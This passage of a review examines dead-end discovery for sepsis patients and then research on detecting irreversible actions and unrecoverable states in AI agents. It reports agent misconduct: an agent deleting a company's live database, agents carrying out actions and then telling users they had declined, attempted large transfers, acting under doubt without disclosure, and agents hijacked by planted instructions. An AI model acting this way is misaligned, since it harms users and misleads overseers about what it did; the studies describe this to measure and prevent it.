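| 4 | 60 of 273 | About 8 | About 88% |

If the survivors' records thinned out as quickly as those of the patients who died, the 48-hour figure would be nearer 60%. The difference hardly matters with so few patients, because five deaths among nine flagged patients would be compatible with a true value between about 21% and 86%.

The figures for 24 and 4 hours are much better, but the researchers counted those hours back from the end of each record, and a doctor at the bedside doesn't know when the record will end. She would get a new reading every four hours, so a survivor who stayed for three days would have 18 chances of a false alarm.

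The duration of a flag is more useful, since a doctor can measure it as it happens, and it probably gives the method's best result. A red flag lasted more than about eight hours in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors. That is roughly 92 deaths and 13 survivors, a predictive value of about 88%.

Dead-end discovery's false positive rate of 0.5% is about as low as that of the two-sign rule for comatose patients after cardiac arrest. But about one in eight of the flagged sepsis patients survived, while only 4 of the 874 patients with a poor prognosis in the pooled cardiac arrest data recovered. The difference arises mainly because nine in ten sepsis patients lived overall, while most of the comatose patients did badly.

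A long red flag also doesn't prove that a patient is in a dead-end, because those 13 or so people had one and survived. A correct flag should never clear, because nobody leaves a dead-end. But 32.6% of the patients who died had a long red flag at some point, and only 22.0% had a red flag four hours before the end. Unless the first figure counts some patients twice, at least a tenth of the patients who died had a long flag that had cleared by then.

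### After the first flag

Fatemi and colleagues also lined up patients at the moment of their first flag, red or yellow. They wanted enough data on either side, so they included only patients with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after it. Of these 151 patients, 77 survived and 74 died. If the first flag marked the entrance to a dead-end, all of them would have died. (The 51% survival rate doesn't apply to flagged patients in general, because the selection leaves out anyone who died or went home within 16 hours.)

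Before the flag, the patients who survived and those who died had similar estimated values and similar scores on SOFA, the severity scale. Afterwards, both groups improved slightly. Then the estimated values of the patients who died fell sharply, while those of the survivors kept rising. Fatemi and colleagues call the flag a "critical point" at which a patient either turns towards recovery or enters a dead-end. They argue that the early similarity rules out the objection that the two groups were different kinds of patients all along.

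The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a casino picks out every gambler who has $100 at noon and sorts them by whether they are broke at midnight. The two groups' average holdings will be identical at noon and diverge afterwards, even if nothing special happened at noon. The researchers similarly chose the moment when each patient's values crossed the same thresholds and then sorted the patients by outcome, so the values were likely to be close at that moment and diverge later. The similar SOFA scores are more informative, but the groups could still differ in something nobody recorded.

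The timing of treatment is also ambiguous. The estimated values began to drop four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends. But doctors also raise doses because a patient is getting worse. The networks' summary of each patient includes the last treatment, so a sudden increase in dose could lower the estimated values. In that case, the flag would partly reflect concern that doctors had already acted on hours earlier.

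One patient's chart shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The estimated values fell abruptly between the fifth and sixth four-hour steps and never recovered. By then, staff had put the patient on a ventilator and started a vasopressor, and a nurse had noted that the family might choose comfort care once a brother arrived. Fatemi and colleagues read the clinical notes as confirming that dead-ends exist. The notes confirm that staff thought the patient might die, but they can't establish that no treatment would have worked. Some of the recorded deaths also followed a decision to stop treatment.

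### Earlier warnings in the 2023 study

Killian and colleagues tested DistDeD, their risk-sensitive version, on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital. All were in the medical intensive care unit, and 13.5% died. The researchers divided the records into one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones, and also trained the 2021 method on these patients for comparison. The test set contained 167 patients who died and about 1,070 who survived.

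DistDeD raised its first flag ten hours earlier on average, which could give doctors valuable time. But the lead was about the same for survivors as for patients who died, and any method can warn earlier by flagging patients more readily. Killian and colleagues list the share of patients who were never flagged at each value of α, the fraction of outcomes, counting from the worst, that DistDeD averages. The table converts those shares into numbers of patients.

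| Method | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, yellow thresholds | 68 (41%) | 118 (11%) | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 97 (58%) | 175 (16%) | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 129 (77%) | 364 (34%) | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 152 (91%) | 745 (70%) | 17% |
| Flagging everyone | 167 (100%) | 1,070 (100%) | 13.5% |

These figures cover the whole stay, so they are closer to what a doctor would see than figures counted back from death. With the 2021 method, flagged patients were about four times as likely to die as unflagged ones (37% against 9%). The flag would help doctors decide whom to look at first, but it would be a very poor basis for stopping treatment, since nearly two-thirds of the flagged patients lived.

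At an α of 0.1, DistDeD caught almost every death, but it also flagged 70% of the survivors. A flag at this setting is not very informative, because the chance of death rises only from 13.5% to 17%. The result at an α of 1 is more impressive, because DistDeD caught 97 deaths instead of 68 with almost the same predictive value. At that setting it averages all outcomes, so this gain doesn't depend on concentrating on the worst cases.

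Killian and colleagues compared the methods across all thresholds using the AUC, the same ranking measure used for the FoRM trauma score (guessing gives 0.5). They also ran an ablation, adding or removing one component at a time.

| | Without the conservative penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only the expected return | 0.66 (the 2021 method) | 0.77 |
| Estimates the whole distribution | 0.77 | 0.79 (DistDeD) |

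The paper describes 0.79 as the mean across values of α in one place and as the maximum in another. If it is the maximum, the comparison slightly favours DistDeD, because the 2021 method has no α to choose. The abstract's "increasing detection by 20%" appears to refer to a 20% relative rise in AUC, which is not the same as detecting 20% more patients.

The gap between the methods may also be smaller than the 0.13 between their scores of 0.79 and 0.66. When Killian and colleagues trained both on three-quarters of the training data, DistDeD scored 0.70 and the 2021 method 0.64, a gap less than half as large. DistDeD scored no better with three-quarters of the data than with one quarter, but rose by 0.09 with the full set. Tuning may be the reason, since the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for DistDeD but kept the older method's network size and learning rate from 2021.

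### What the flag measures

The method departs from the definition of a dead-end in three ways: it uses a red threshold of −0.25 instead of −1, the median treatment instead of the best one, and an action set limited to fluids and vasopressors. These are sensible choices for an alarm, but all three make the method flag patients who could still be saved. But Fatemi and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to overestimate values, which makes patients look safer than they are and leads to fewer flags. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so there is no reason to think that the patients with a red flag are the ones in dead-ends.

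The flag measures a raised risk of death, estimated from a patient's recent condition and treatment. The evidence supports this well for this hospital. The method's purpose is to detect whether better treatment could lower that risk. The flag may do this too, but neither study shows that it does.

Neither paper compares its method with an ordinary mortality model, though that would help. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a model trained on immediate outcomes shouldn't be expected to give equivalent results, because it lacks the formal link to the lowest achievable probability of death. That is true of exact values, but whether trained networks keep any of this advantage is an open question. If an ordinary model flagged the same patients just as early, the advantage would be hard to believe. The 2021 study does compare its values with SOFA. Most of the patients already had high SOFA scores,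 and the estimated values fell more sharply as patients got worse, so the method probably adds some information to that score.

### Why a flagged treatment may be the better one

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) identifies confounding as the core difficulty of learning treatments from intensive care records. The sickest patients get different treatments, for reasons the records only partly capture, and this can make a helpful treatment look deadly.

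Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but 200 of them have mottled skin, a sign of poor blood flow. Their doctors can see the skin, but it isn't one of the 44 recorded variables. The doctors mostly give a high dose of vasopressor to the patients with mottled skin and a low dose to the others. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 20 of 40 died (50%) | 64 of 160 died (40%) |
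| Normal skin | 72 of 720 died (10%) | 4 of 80 died (5%) |
| All patients | 92 of 760 died (12%) | 68 of 240 died (28%) |

The high dose lowers the death rate in both groups. But a network without data on the skin would learn a value of about −0.28 for the high dose and −0.12 for the low one, so the better treatment would get a red flag and the worse one would get no flag.

More records of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The conservative penalty wouldn't either, because it mainly lowers the values of rare treatments, and both doses are common here. More generally, Zhao points out that conservative algorithms reduce guesswork about treatments outside the data but can't recover a causal effect that the data don't identify. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave the "causal entanglement" of treatments and outcomes to later work. Killian and colleagues also acknowledge it, stating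 that they make no causal claims about individual treatments.

Researchers can catch some mistakes of this kind by changing a patient's readings and seeing how the model responds. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, did this with two treatment models and data from MIMIC-III. As they raised the lactate, one model recommended less vasopressor, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. They warn that when patients move to comfort care and their treatment is withdrawn, models can copy that withdrawal, and that the standard scores don't reveal it. Researchers could run a similar check on the dead-end networks, for example by raising a patient's lactate and seeing which treatments gain or lose a flag.

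The choice of outcome can also reverse a result. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies on 47,144 intensive care stays, one to reduce only pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients died slightly more often when their doctors' doses were closer to the first policy (a correlation of 0.12) and less often when the doses were closer to the second (−0.32). These are only correlations, and the difference came from how the policies treated patients with many other illnesses.

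Still, the result matters for dead-end discovery, which treats discharge from intensive care as recovery. A patient who leaves the unit and dies a week later counts as a success in the training data, so a treatment that only postpones death could look safe.

### What happens inside a four-hour block

Dividing records into regular blocks of time can change the apparent order of events. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied this in 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. When doctors raised the insulin because glucose was too high, they typically did so within about 14 minutes, so the reading and the response usually fell in the same block.

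Suppose a patient's glucose is high at 9:50 and the doctor raises the insulin at 10:04. A common method divides the record into blocks, here 4:00–8:00 and 8:00–12:00, and pairs the new dose with the average glucose from the earlier block, which was normal. The high reading is counted in the next state, so the processed data make it look as if the doctor raised the insulin for no reason and the glucose then rose. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs, even with one-hour blocks. The alternative is to average readings and treatments over the same block, but then the state that supposedly prompted a treatment can include readings taken after it.

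To test whether this does harm, Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients. They trained three algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, on records with the original timing and on processed versions of the same records. Every algorithm trained on four-hour blocks controlled glucose worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained with the original timing. The usual retrospective evaluation, using the same four-hour blocks, did not reveal the problem and predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved.

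The simulation is simpler than a real intensive care unit, and its decision times were random, whereas doctors act faster when a patient deteriorates. Its algorithms also chose doses, while dead-end discovery only raises flags. The 60% therefore can't be carried over to sepsis, although the mechanism probably applies there too. Vasopressors work within minutes, and Fatemi and colleagues average each variable over four hours, so one average can mix blood pressures from before and after a change of dose. They processed the test data in the same way as the training data, so good test results don't rule out this kind of error. The one-hour blocks of the 2023 study should reduce it, though the insulin data suggest they won't remove it.

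### Testing beyond one hospital's records

Fatemi and colleagues note that they had no data from a second hospital, didn't ask doctors to review the treatments the method flagged, and didn't examine whether it works equally well across demographic groups. They also expected newer offline methods to improve the estimates, and the 2023 study found that they did.

The 2023 study, however, isn't an external validation. MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, and their years overlap (2008–2019 and 2001–2012). Killian and colleagues also trained new networks on the MIMIC-IV patients, so they didn't test whether the original networks work on patients from other hospitals. They add that their method handles only a fixed set of treatments and a single illness, and that nobody has validated it thoroughly enough for immediate use. At the time, they were working with clinicians to apply it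 to real problems in healthcare.

Few methods of this kind have been tested beyond past records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five, including the 2021 dead-end study, relied entirely on past records, and two used simulations. Only three included a trial with people, and those concerned type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, not sepsis.

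Zhao recommends moving from past records to other hospitals, then to a silent trial, and only then to controlled use in care. In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. Such a trial of dead-end discovery would be fairly cheap and would show how often flagged patients die when nobody knows in advance when the record will end. Finding out whether avoiding flagged treatments saves lives would require a trial in which only some teams see the flags.

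Even such a trial could refute the claim about dead-ends but not confirm it. If patients with red flags survived more often when their doctors changed the treatment, many of them had not been in a dead-end. If they died just as often, it might be because nothing could have saved them, or because the doctors didn't try the treatment that would have worked.

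## How AI systems are made to recognise irreversible actions and unrecoverable states

A warning at either of two moments might have stopped the AI agent from deleting PocketOS's live database. Just before the deletion, a check on the command could have shown that neither the agent nor its user could reverse it. A warning could also have come earlier, when the agent decided to delete a storage volume to fix a credential problem. The task was already going wrong by then, though nothing had been lost.

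Researchers are building detectors that check whether an action is irreversible before it runs. They are also building detectors that check whether a task has reached an unrecoverable state, much as dead-end discovery does for patients.

### Rating actions before they run

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi proposed sorting agents' actions into five classes, according to what it would take to undo them.

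| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved copy of the earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
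| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission |

An action counts as R1 only if the saved copy is complete, the agent can write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A message to a customer belongs in R4 even if the sender can delete it, since the customer may already have read it. Any action the software doesn't recognise also counts as R4.

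The PocketOS deletion would probably be R3 for someone who knew the hosting company kept off-site backups, and R4 for everyone else. The choice between the two ratings would have made little difference, because the scheme's accompanying software requires approval from R2 upwards.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) presents an earlier scheme for users who change their minds while an agent is working. It has four classes, none of them equivalent to R3. An agent that has only read files can change course with nothing to undo. If it has booked a ticket, somebody pays the cancellation fee, and if it has settled a payment, better planning won't bring the money back. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reversibility limits an agent's flexibility, which follows almost directly from their definitions. A useful consequence is that a more capable model can't make an action easier to undo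 once it has acted, but a better tool can, such as a delete command that keeps a copy for a week.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In draft ratings written with the help of AI, they put 333 tools in R0. They put 115 of the other 203, which do change something, in R4.

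Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The new rating matched the draft in 75 cases, was more severe in 67 and less severe in 6. The 51% agreement doesn't measure the draft's accuracy, because Sufi was a coauthor who approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, and the sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2. Still, the draft had put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, and after the review only two tools had that rating. Claims of exact reversibility evidently depend on assumptions that a second reader may not share, such as whether a change still counts as private if it sends somebody a notification.

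### When undoing erases someone else's work

A claim that an action is exactly reversible can be true at first and become false later. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the colleague's work along with the agent's edit. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

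If an agent creates a table in a database, somebody adds a row to it, and the agent then undoes its action by deleting the table, the row is lost. A before-and-after comparison would still show a perfect recovery, because the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. The experiment tested an undo command in Git, the system many programmers use to keep versions of their code. The command steps back by one saved change, so if a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, it removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's in place.

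A reversibility rating given in advance describes the situation just after the tool runs. An action that could be undone at noon may be irreversible by one o'clock because someone has built on the result. In the terms used for patients, the set of available actions has shrunk while no one was monitoring it.

To see what their software would stop, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 of these, the attack succeeded and the researchers could link it to a particular action. Their software would have held all 29 actions for approval, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have held 18. The software would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak.

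In the 1,209 harmless runs, however, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more often than the simple rule (1,895). One reason to want finer classes is that they might spare people needless requests, and in this test they did not. (How people respond to a stream of such requests is another matter.)

### Searching for a way back

Each time an agent proposes a change, the program in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and blocks the change if it can't find a good enough sequence.

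The program relies on a list that people write by hand for each set of tools, showing which tool undoes which and under what conditions. It compares those conditions with the current data, puts together a recovery sequence and gives every step a score between 0 and 1:

- an exact reversal scores *w*, the list-writer's confidence in it;
- a reversal that works only within certain limits scores *w* if the limits hold and 0 if they don't;
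- a step that compensates for the change scores *w* × (1 − loss);
- an effect that nobody can take back scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program rejects any sequence that scores below 0.80. For example, if *w* is 0.9 and cancelling a booking loses 5% of its value, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the agent may go ahead.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran six models, with 150 runs for each combination of model and business. The average reward for completing tasks rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The table shows three of the models.

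| Model | Airline, no check | Airline, with POLAR | Shop, no check | Shop, with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The check helped weaker models with airline tasks and held back the stronger ones. In the shop, it mostly blocked returns and exchanges of goods customers had already received. Returns and exchanges have effects the agent can't reverse, but customers may well want them. A check based only on reversibility can't distinguish wanted irreversible actions from unwanted ones.

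The gain on airline tasks may not come from the search. In one variant, Kang and colleagues let the program use only exact reversals. The airline's list contains none, so the program refused almost every change, and the reward rose by 0.087. The full version raised it by 0.080 in the same tests. Blocking changes to bookings seems to have been enough to produce the gain for a weak model. The researchers also never ran the recovery sequences to see whether they worked, and they point out that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented.

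### Capping words that lead to a bad ending

Rating and searching both deal with a single proposed action, while dead-end theory concerns where a whole sequence of actions is heading. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023) brought the theory to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the bad outcome is a finished text that a classifier rates as toxic.

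Strict dead-ends hardly exist in text generation, because a writer can steer almost any sentence to a harmless end. Cao and colleagues therefore define a β-dead-end as a text from which a toxic ending follows with a probability of at least β. They then apply the cap from dead-end discovery to each token. If the chance of a toxic ending after a token is 70%, the model may pick that token at most 30% of the time.

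Cao and colleagues had to train their network differently from dead-end discovery, which uses the highest value among 25 treatments at the next step. A language model has a vast number of possible next tokens, and one of them nearly always looks harmless, so the highest value would always be close to zero and no text would seem dangerous. Cao and colleagues instead use the value of the token that actually came next in the training text. Their network therefore estimates how a text will probably end if the writing goes on as usual, which is closer to what an ordinary mortality model estimates than to the lowest achievable risk. This makes the caps stricter, and the guarantee still holds when the values are exact.

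They used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 25 continuations of each toxic prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 83.2% to 18.5% when they also banned every token with an estimated risk above 60%. Stricter settings made the text somewhat less natural. The same small network worked on the much larger GPT-3 because the two models share a vocabulary.

These models are long out of date, but the setting explains why the method did well. The text contains the whole state, whereas medical records leave out signs that doctors can see, such as mottled skin. A mistaken cap usually does no more harm than making a sentence slightly duller. An agent working on a company's servers can't see the whole state, and a mistaken cap on its actions can do more harm.

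### Learning which states are still safe

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for *viable* states, from which some course of action avoids failure for ever. They begin with every state in which nothing has failed yet and shrink the set round by round:

K_(k+1) = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k),

where Pre(K) contains the states with at least one action that is certain to lead into K. Picture a car heading for a wall. The first round removes the positions from which the next step hits the wall whatever the driver does. The next round removes those from which every move leads to one of the positions already removed. In the end, the set contains only positions from which the car can still stop or turn away.

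Every state outside the final set is a dead-end if outcomes don't depend on chance. If they do, even a state with a 99% chance of staying safe falls outside the set, because viability, like the definition of a rescue state, requires certainty. Hardly any intensive care patients would be in a viable state by this standard, so the method suits robots better than patients.

Wang and Zhang learn the sets from past records, without a model of how the car or robot moves. Because the sets only shrink, wrongly removing a safe state is much worse than wrongly keeping an unsafe one. A later round can still remove the unsafe state, but no later round can restore the safe one, and other states may be removed too because their only safe route led through it.

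Two safeguards reduce this risk. The network removes a state only if the estimated share of recorded actions that lead safely onwards falls below a threshold, usually 10%. Whatever the network estimates, a state also stays in the set for round *k* if a recorded run continued safely from there for at least *k* steps. A doctor could reason similarly, since a single survivor refutes the claim that a patient in exactly that condition must die. When Wang and Zhang removed the second safeguard in tests on simulated robots, the robots broke more safety limits and earned less reward.

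They could check the method against a near-exact answer for a simulated car steering round an obstacle.

| Method | Safe states wrongly rejected | Unsafe states wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang's | 0.62% | 0.42% |
| FISOR, an earlier method that discounts later outcomes | 5.52% | 0.00% |

FISOR's errors would be tolerable in an alarm, which should miss as little as possible, but much worse in a rule for giving up, because FISOR wrongly rules out about nine times as many safe states as the newer method. The newer method also stayed within the safety limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks in the main test. However, the proof that it finds the right set of states assumes that chance plays no part and covers only safe routes that appear often enough in the records. The method can permanently exclude a safe state if the only way out of it was never recorded.

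### Where a failed run was lost

Researchers can copy a software agent's situation and rerun it from that point, which doctors can't do with a patient in intensive care. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix real software bugs. They rebuilt the exact situation after various steps and let the same agent continue from each one repeatedly. The share of these runs that succeed estimates V(*h*), the probability that the agent still succeeds after history *h* with the steps it has left.

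Shen and colleagues certify a point of no return when they are 95% confident that the probability of success on restarting from that point is below 15% and stays there for the rest of the run. They typically base this on 24 restarts without a success, which gives an upper bound of about 12% by the formula used for cardiac arrest. A run past this point may therefore still have a small chance of success. Tracing one run took 331 restarts on average.

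The biggest drop in the agent's chances of success typically came a little over a quarter of the way through a run, and the point of no return came six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the biggest drop came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, a simple file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before that step and in none from after it. A detector that checked only for destructive or visible actions would have missed this step. In 30 of the runs, though, the agent's chances fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss.

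The researchers also asked four AI models to read the failed runs and mark the first mistake. Of the 162 steps the models marked, 43 came after the point of no return. The agent's chances didn't fall at 107 of the 162 (66%). The two newest models also found a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop in the agent's chances at five of the ten steps the researchers could check. The models marked the decisive step only seven times, but this is less damning because simulations suggest that the restart method itself would find that exact step only 28% of the time.

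The measured curves were useful for deciding when to start again. Restarting at the best measured point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, whereas restarting where a judge had marked a mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. When Shen and colleagues actually restarted 30 of the runs from the beginning, eight times each, the agent succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

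The agent could still complete the task after losing the attempt, because it was allowed to start afresh. V also describes only one agent with a limited number of steps, whereas a dead-end is defined by every possible policy, so a better model or a programmer might have rescued many of these runs. The method also requires researchers to rebuild a situation exactly, which they managed for about three-quarters of the runs they tried. That is not possible once an agent has deleted a live database or paid the wrong supplier.

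### Warning while the run is under way

Nobody can restart an agent hundreds of times before each step of real work, so other researchers try to predict failure from a single run. Their results can look better than they are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only facts about a coding task known before the agent starts, yet ranks a success above a failure 84% of the time, within the range of monitors that watch the agent at work. Such a monitor may therefore have learned to recognise hard tasks rather than failing runs, much as a model could predict deaths in intensive care from age and diagnosis without learning whether treatment is working.

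This effect was strong in the runs that Shen and colleagues collected. Their agent tried each of 150 tasks eight times. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28, so the outcome was the same in every run for 70% of the tasks. A monitor has to separate good runs from bad runs of the same task to show that it detects a run going wrong.

An agent's own confidence seems to be a poor early sign of failure. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured it during long research tasks. At the last step, confidence was 15 percentage points above its earlier average in runs that ended with a correct answer and 6 points below it in runs that ended with a wrong one. Earlier confidence was of limited use for predicting failure, partly because agents change course, and by the last step little of the run can still be saved.

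*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports more success with internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, which predicted failure before the agent's behaviour became equally informative. This is consistent with the result on confidence, since activations may contain information that the model's stated certainty or choice of words doesn't reflect. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and the activations might also reflect how hard the task is.

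*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from what an observer can see, since web agents' internals are often inaccessible. Its training labels split each failed run at the first serious error that the agent didn't correct. This rule is sensible, but when Shen and colleagues tested similar labels on coding agents, most of the labels marked steps where the chance of success hadn't changed. A monitor can therefore reproduce its labels very well and still learn the wrong boundary.

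Better prediction may not be what is most lacking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. Most of the runs already contained the evidence that would have stopped them, and nobody used it. An agent noticed the problem in about a third of them, but the response never removed the faulty state. (The study used AI tools to classify the faults, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

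### Whether agents hold back on their own

An agent could also recognise by itself that it shouldn't act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair are identical except that one has a flaw that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as missing information, a contradiction or a broken tool. An agent scores only if it completes the sound task and declines, or asks about, the faulty one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

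The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. On average, the models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly and 59% of the faulty ones. They were no more likely to hold back correctly when the task would change something (58.5%) than when the user wanted only information (61.8%).

In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent carried out the action and then told the user that it had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A late refusal like this is worse than none, because the user has no reason to look for damage. The rate varied widely between models, and GPT-5.1 acted before refusing in about one in ten of the faulty tasks that involved a change. In three cases a model tried to transfer $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough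 money.

Lack of information explains only some of these failures. In tasks where the problem emerged partway through, the agent had already seen the evidence in 74% of the runs where it wrongly went ahead. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame compliance bias, their term for the way training, benchmarks and product statistics all reward an agent for finishing, so that a lucky guess scores better than a sensible question. They propose a separate check that runs before each tool call and blocks it if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm the current state, or if nobody has authorised a high-impact step. Across 144 scenarios, the check stopped 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and left 75–92% of the authorised scenarios usable, which would be a real improvement even though roughly one hazardous action in ten still got through.

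Newer models do better, at least when they have the evidence available. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named passenger's flight when two reservations matched the name. They varied what the search tool returned and counted how often the agent went ahead without asking.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
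|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models looked up the second reservation whenever the count revealed it. When nothing did, they nearly always cancelled the one they saw. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid this only by asking or holding back just as often when there is only one reservation, because it can't tell the two situations apart. Doctors face the same limit when two patients have identical charts. A better search tool removes this limit, while a more careful agent can only ask more questions.

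They also tested reversible actions by giving 13 of the earlier agents a tool that could restore whatever they had cancelled or deleted. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often. That can be reasonable, since a mistake does less harm if someone can reverse it. Zhao and colleagues accept acting under doubt only if the agent tells the user about the doubt while there is still time to object. Twelve of the agents acted even though the search count included a second record, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who doesn't know there was doubt has no reason to ask for the undo, and somebody else may have built on the mistake before anyone notices it.

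## Uncertain labels: when acting on a prediction hides whether it was right

Building or testing a warning requires past cases with known outcomes, but withdrawing treatment makes some of those outcomes unreliable. If doctors predict that a comatose patient won't recover and stop her ventilator, she dies, and the prediction looks correct. It may have been right, but if she would have woken on the fifth day, acting on the prediction caused the death that seems to confirm it. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people act on it.

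### How a 10% chance turns into 1%

Suppose 1,000 patients have a bad sign, and 100 of them would recover if they all got full treatment. Their doctors think the sign is hopeless and withdraw treatment from 90% of them, with no idea which ones would have recovered. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Would recover with treatment | Would die anyway | Recoveries in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors withdraw treatment | 90 | 810 | 0 |
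| Doctors continue treatment | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 10 |

The records contain 10 recoveries among 1,000 patients, or 1%, although the true chance of recovery is 10%. Of the 990 deaths, 90 were avoidable, but no one can tell which from the charts. If *r* is the true chance of recovery and *w* is the share of patients whose treatment doctors withdraw, the recorded chance is *r*(1 − *w*). When *w* is 100%, the records contain no recoveries, whatever *r* is.

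The records also understate the sign's false positive rate, which is the share of recoverable patients who have the sign. Suppose another 1,000 patients don't have the sign, all get full treatment, and 600 of them recover. If doctors treated everyone fully, 700 patients would recover, 100 of them with the sign, for a false positive rate of 14%. The records contain only 610 recoveries, 10 of them with the sign, which gives a rate of 1.6%.

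Leaving out everyone whose treatment doctors withdrew gives the right answer here, since 10 of the remaining 100 patients recovered, but only because the doctors chose blindly. Real doctors tend to keep treating the patients who look most promising. If they had picked well enough that 30 of the 100 recovered, the same method would put the chance of recovery at 30% and make the sign look much less serious than it is. Without an assumption about how doctors chose, the original records establish only that between 10 and 910 of the 1,000 patients could have recovered.

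### Mistakes that leave no trace

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that care teams can't learn from predictions like these. Their example is Hans, a fictional 62-year-old in a coma after cardiac arrest. A test indicates severe brain damage, his family and doctor agree to stop treatment, and he dies. If Hans would have recovered, Mertens and colleagues call the prophecy *transformative*, because it changed the outcome. If he would have done badly anyway, they call it *operative*, because it changed only how the outcome came about.

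Ethicists worry mostly about transformative prophecies, where acting on a prediction causes an outcome that would not otherwise have happened. Mertens and colleagues point out that operative prophecies, where the outcome would have happened anyway, are just as useless for research, because nobody can tell the two apart afterwards. Even a correct prediction of a poor outcome provides no evidence that the test works if doctors act on it. By contrast, if a test wrongly predicts a good outcome, treatment continues and doctors can see the mistake.

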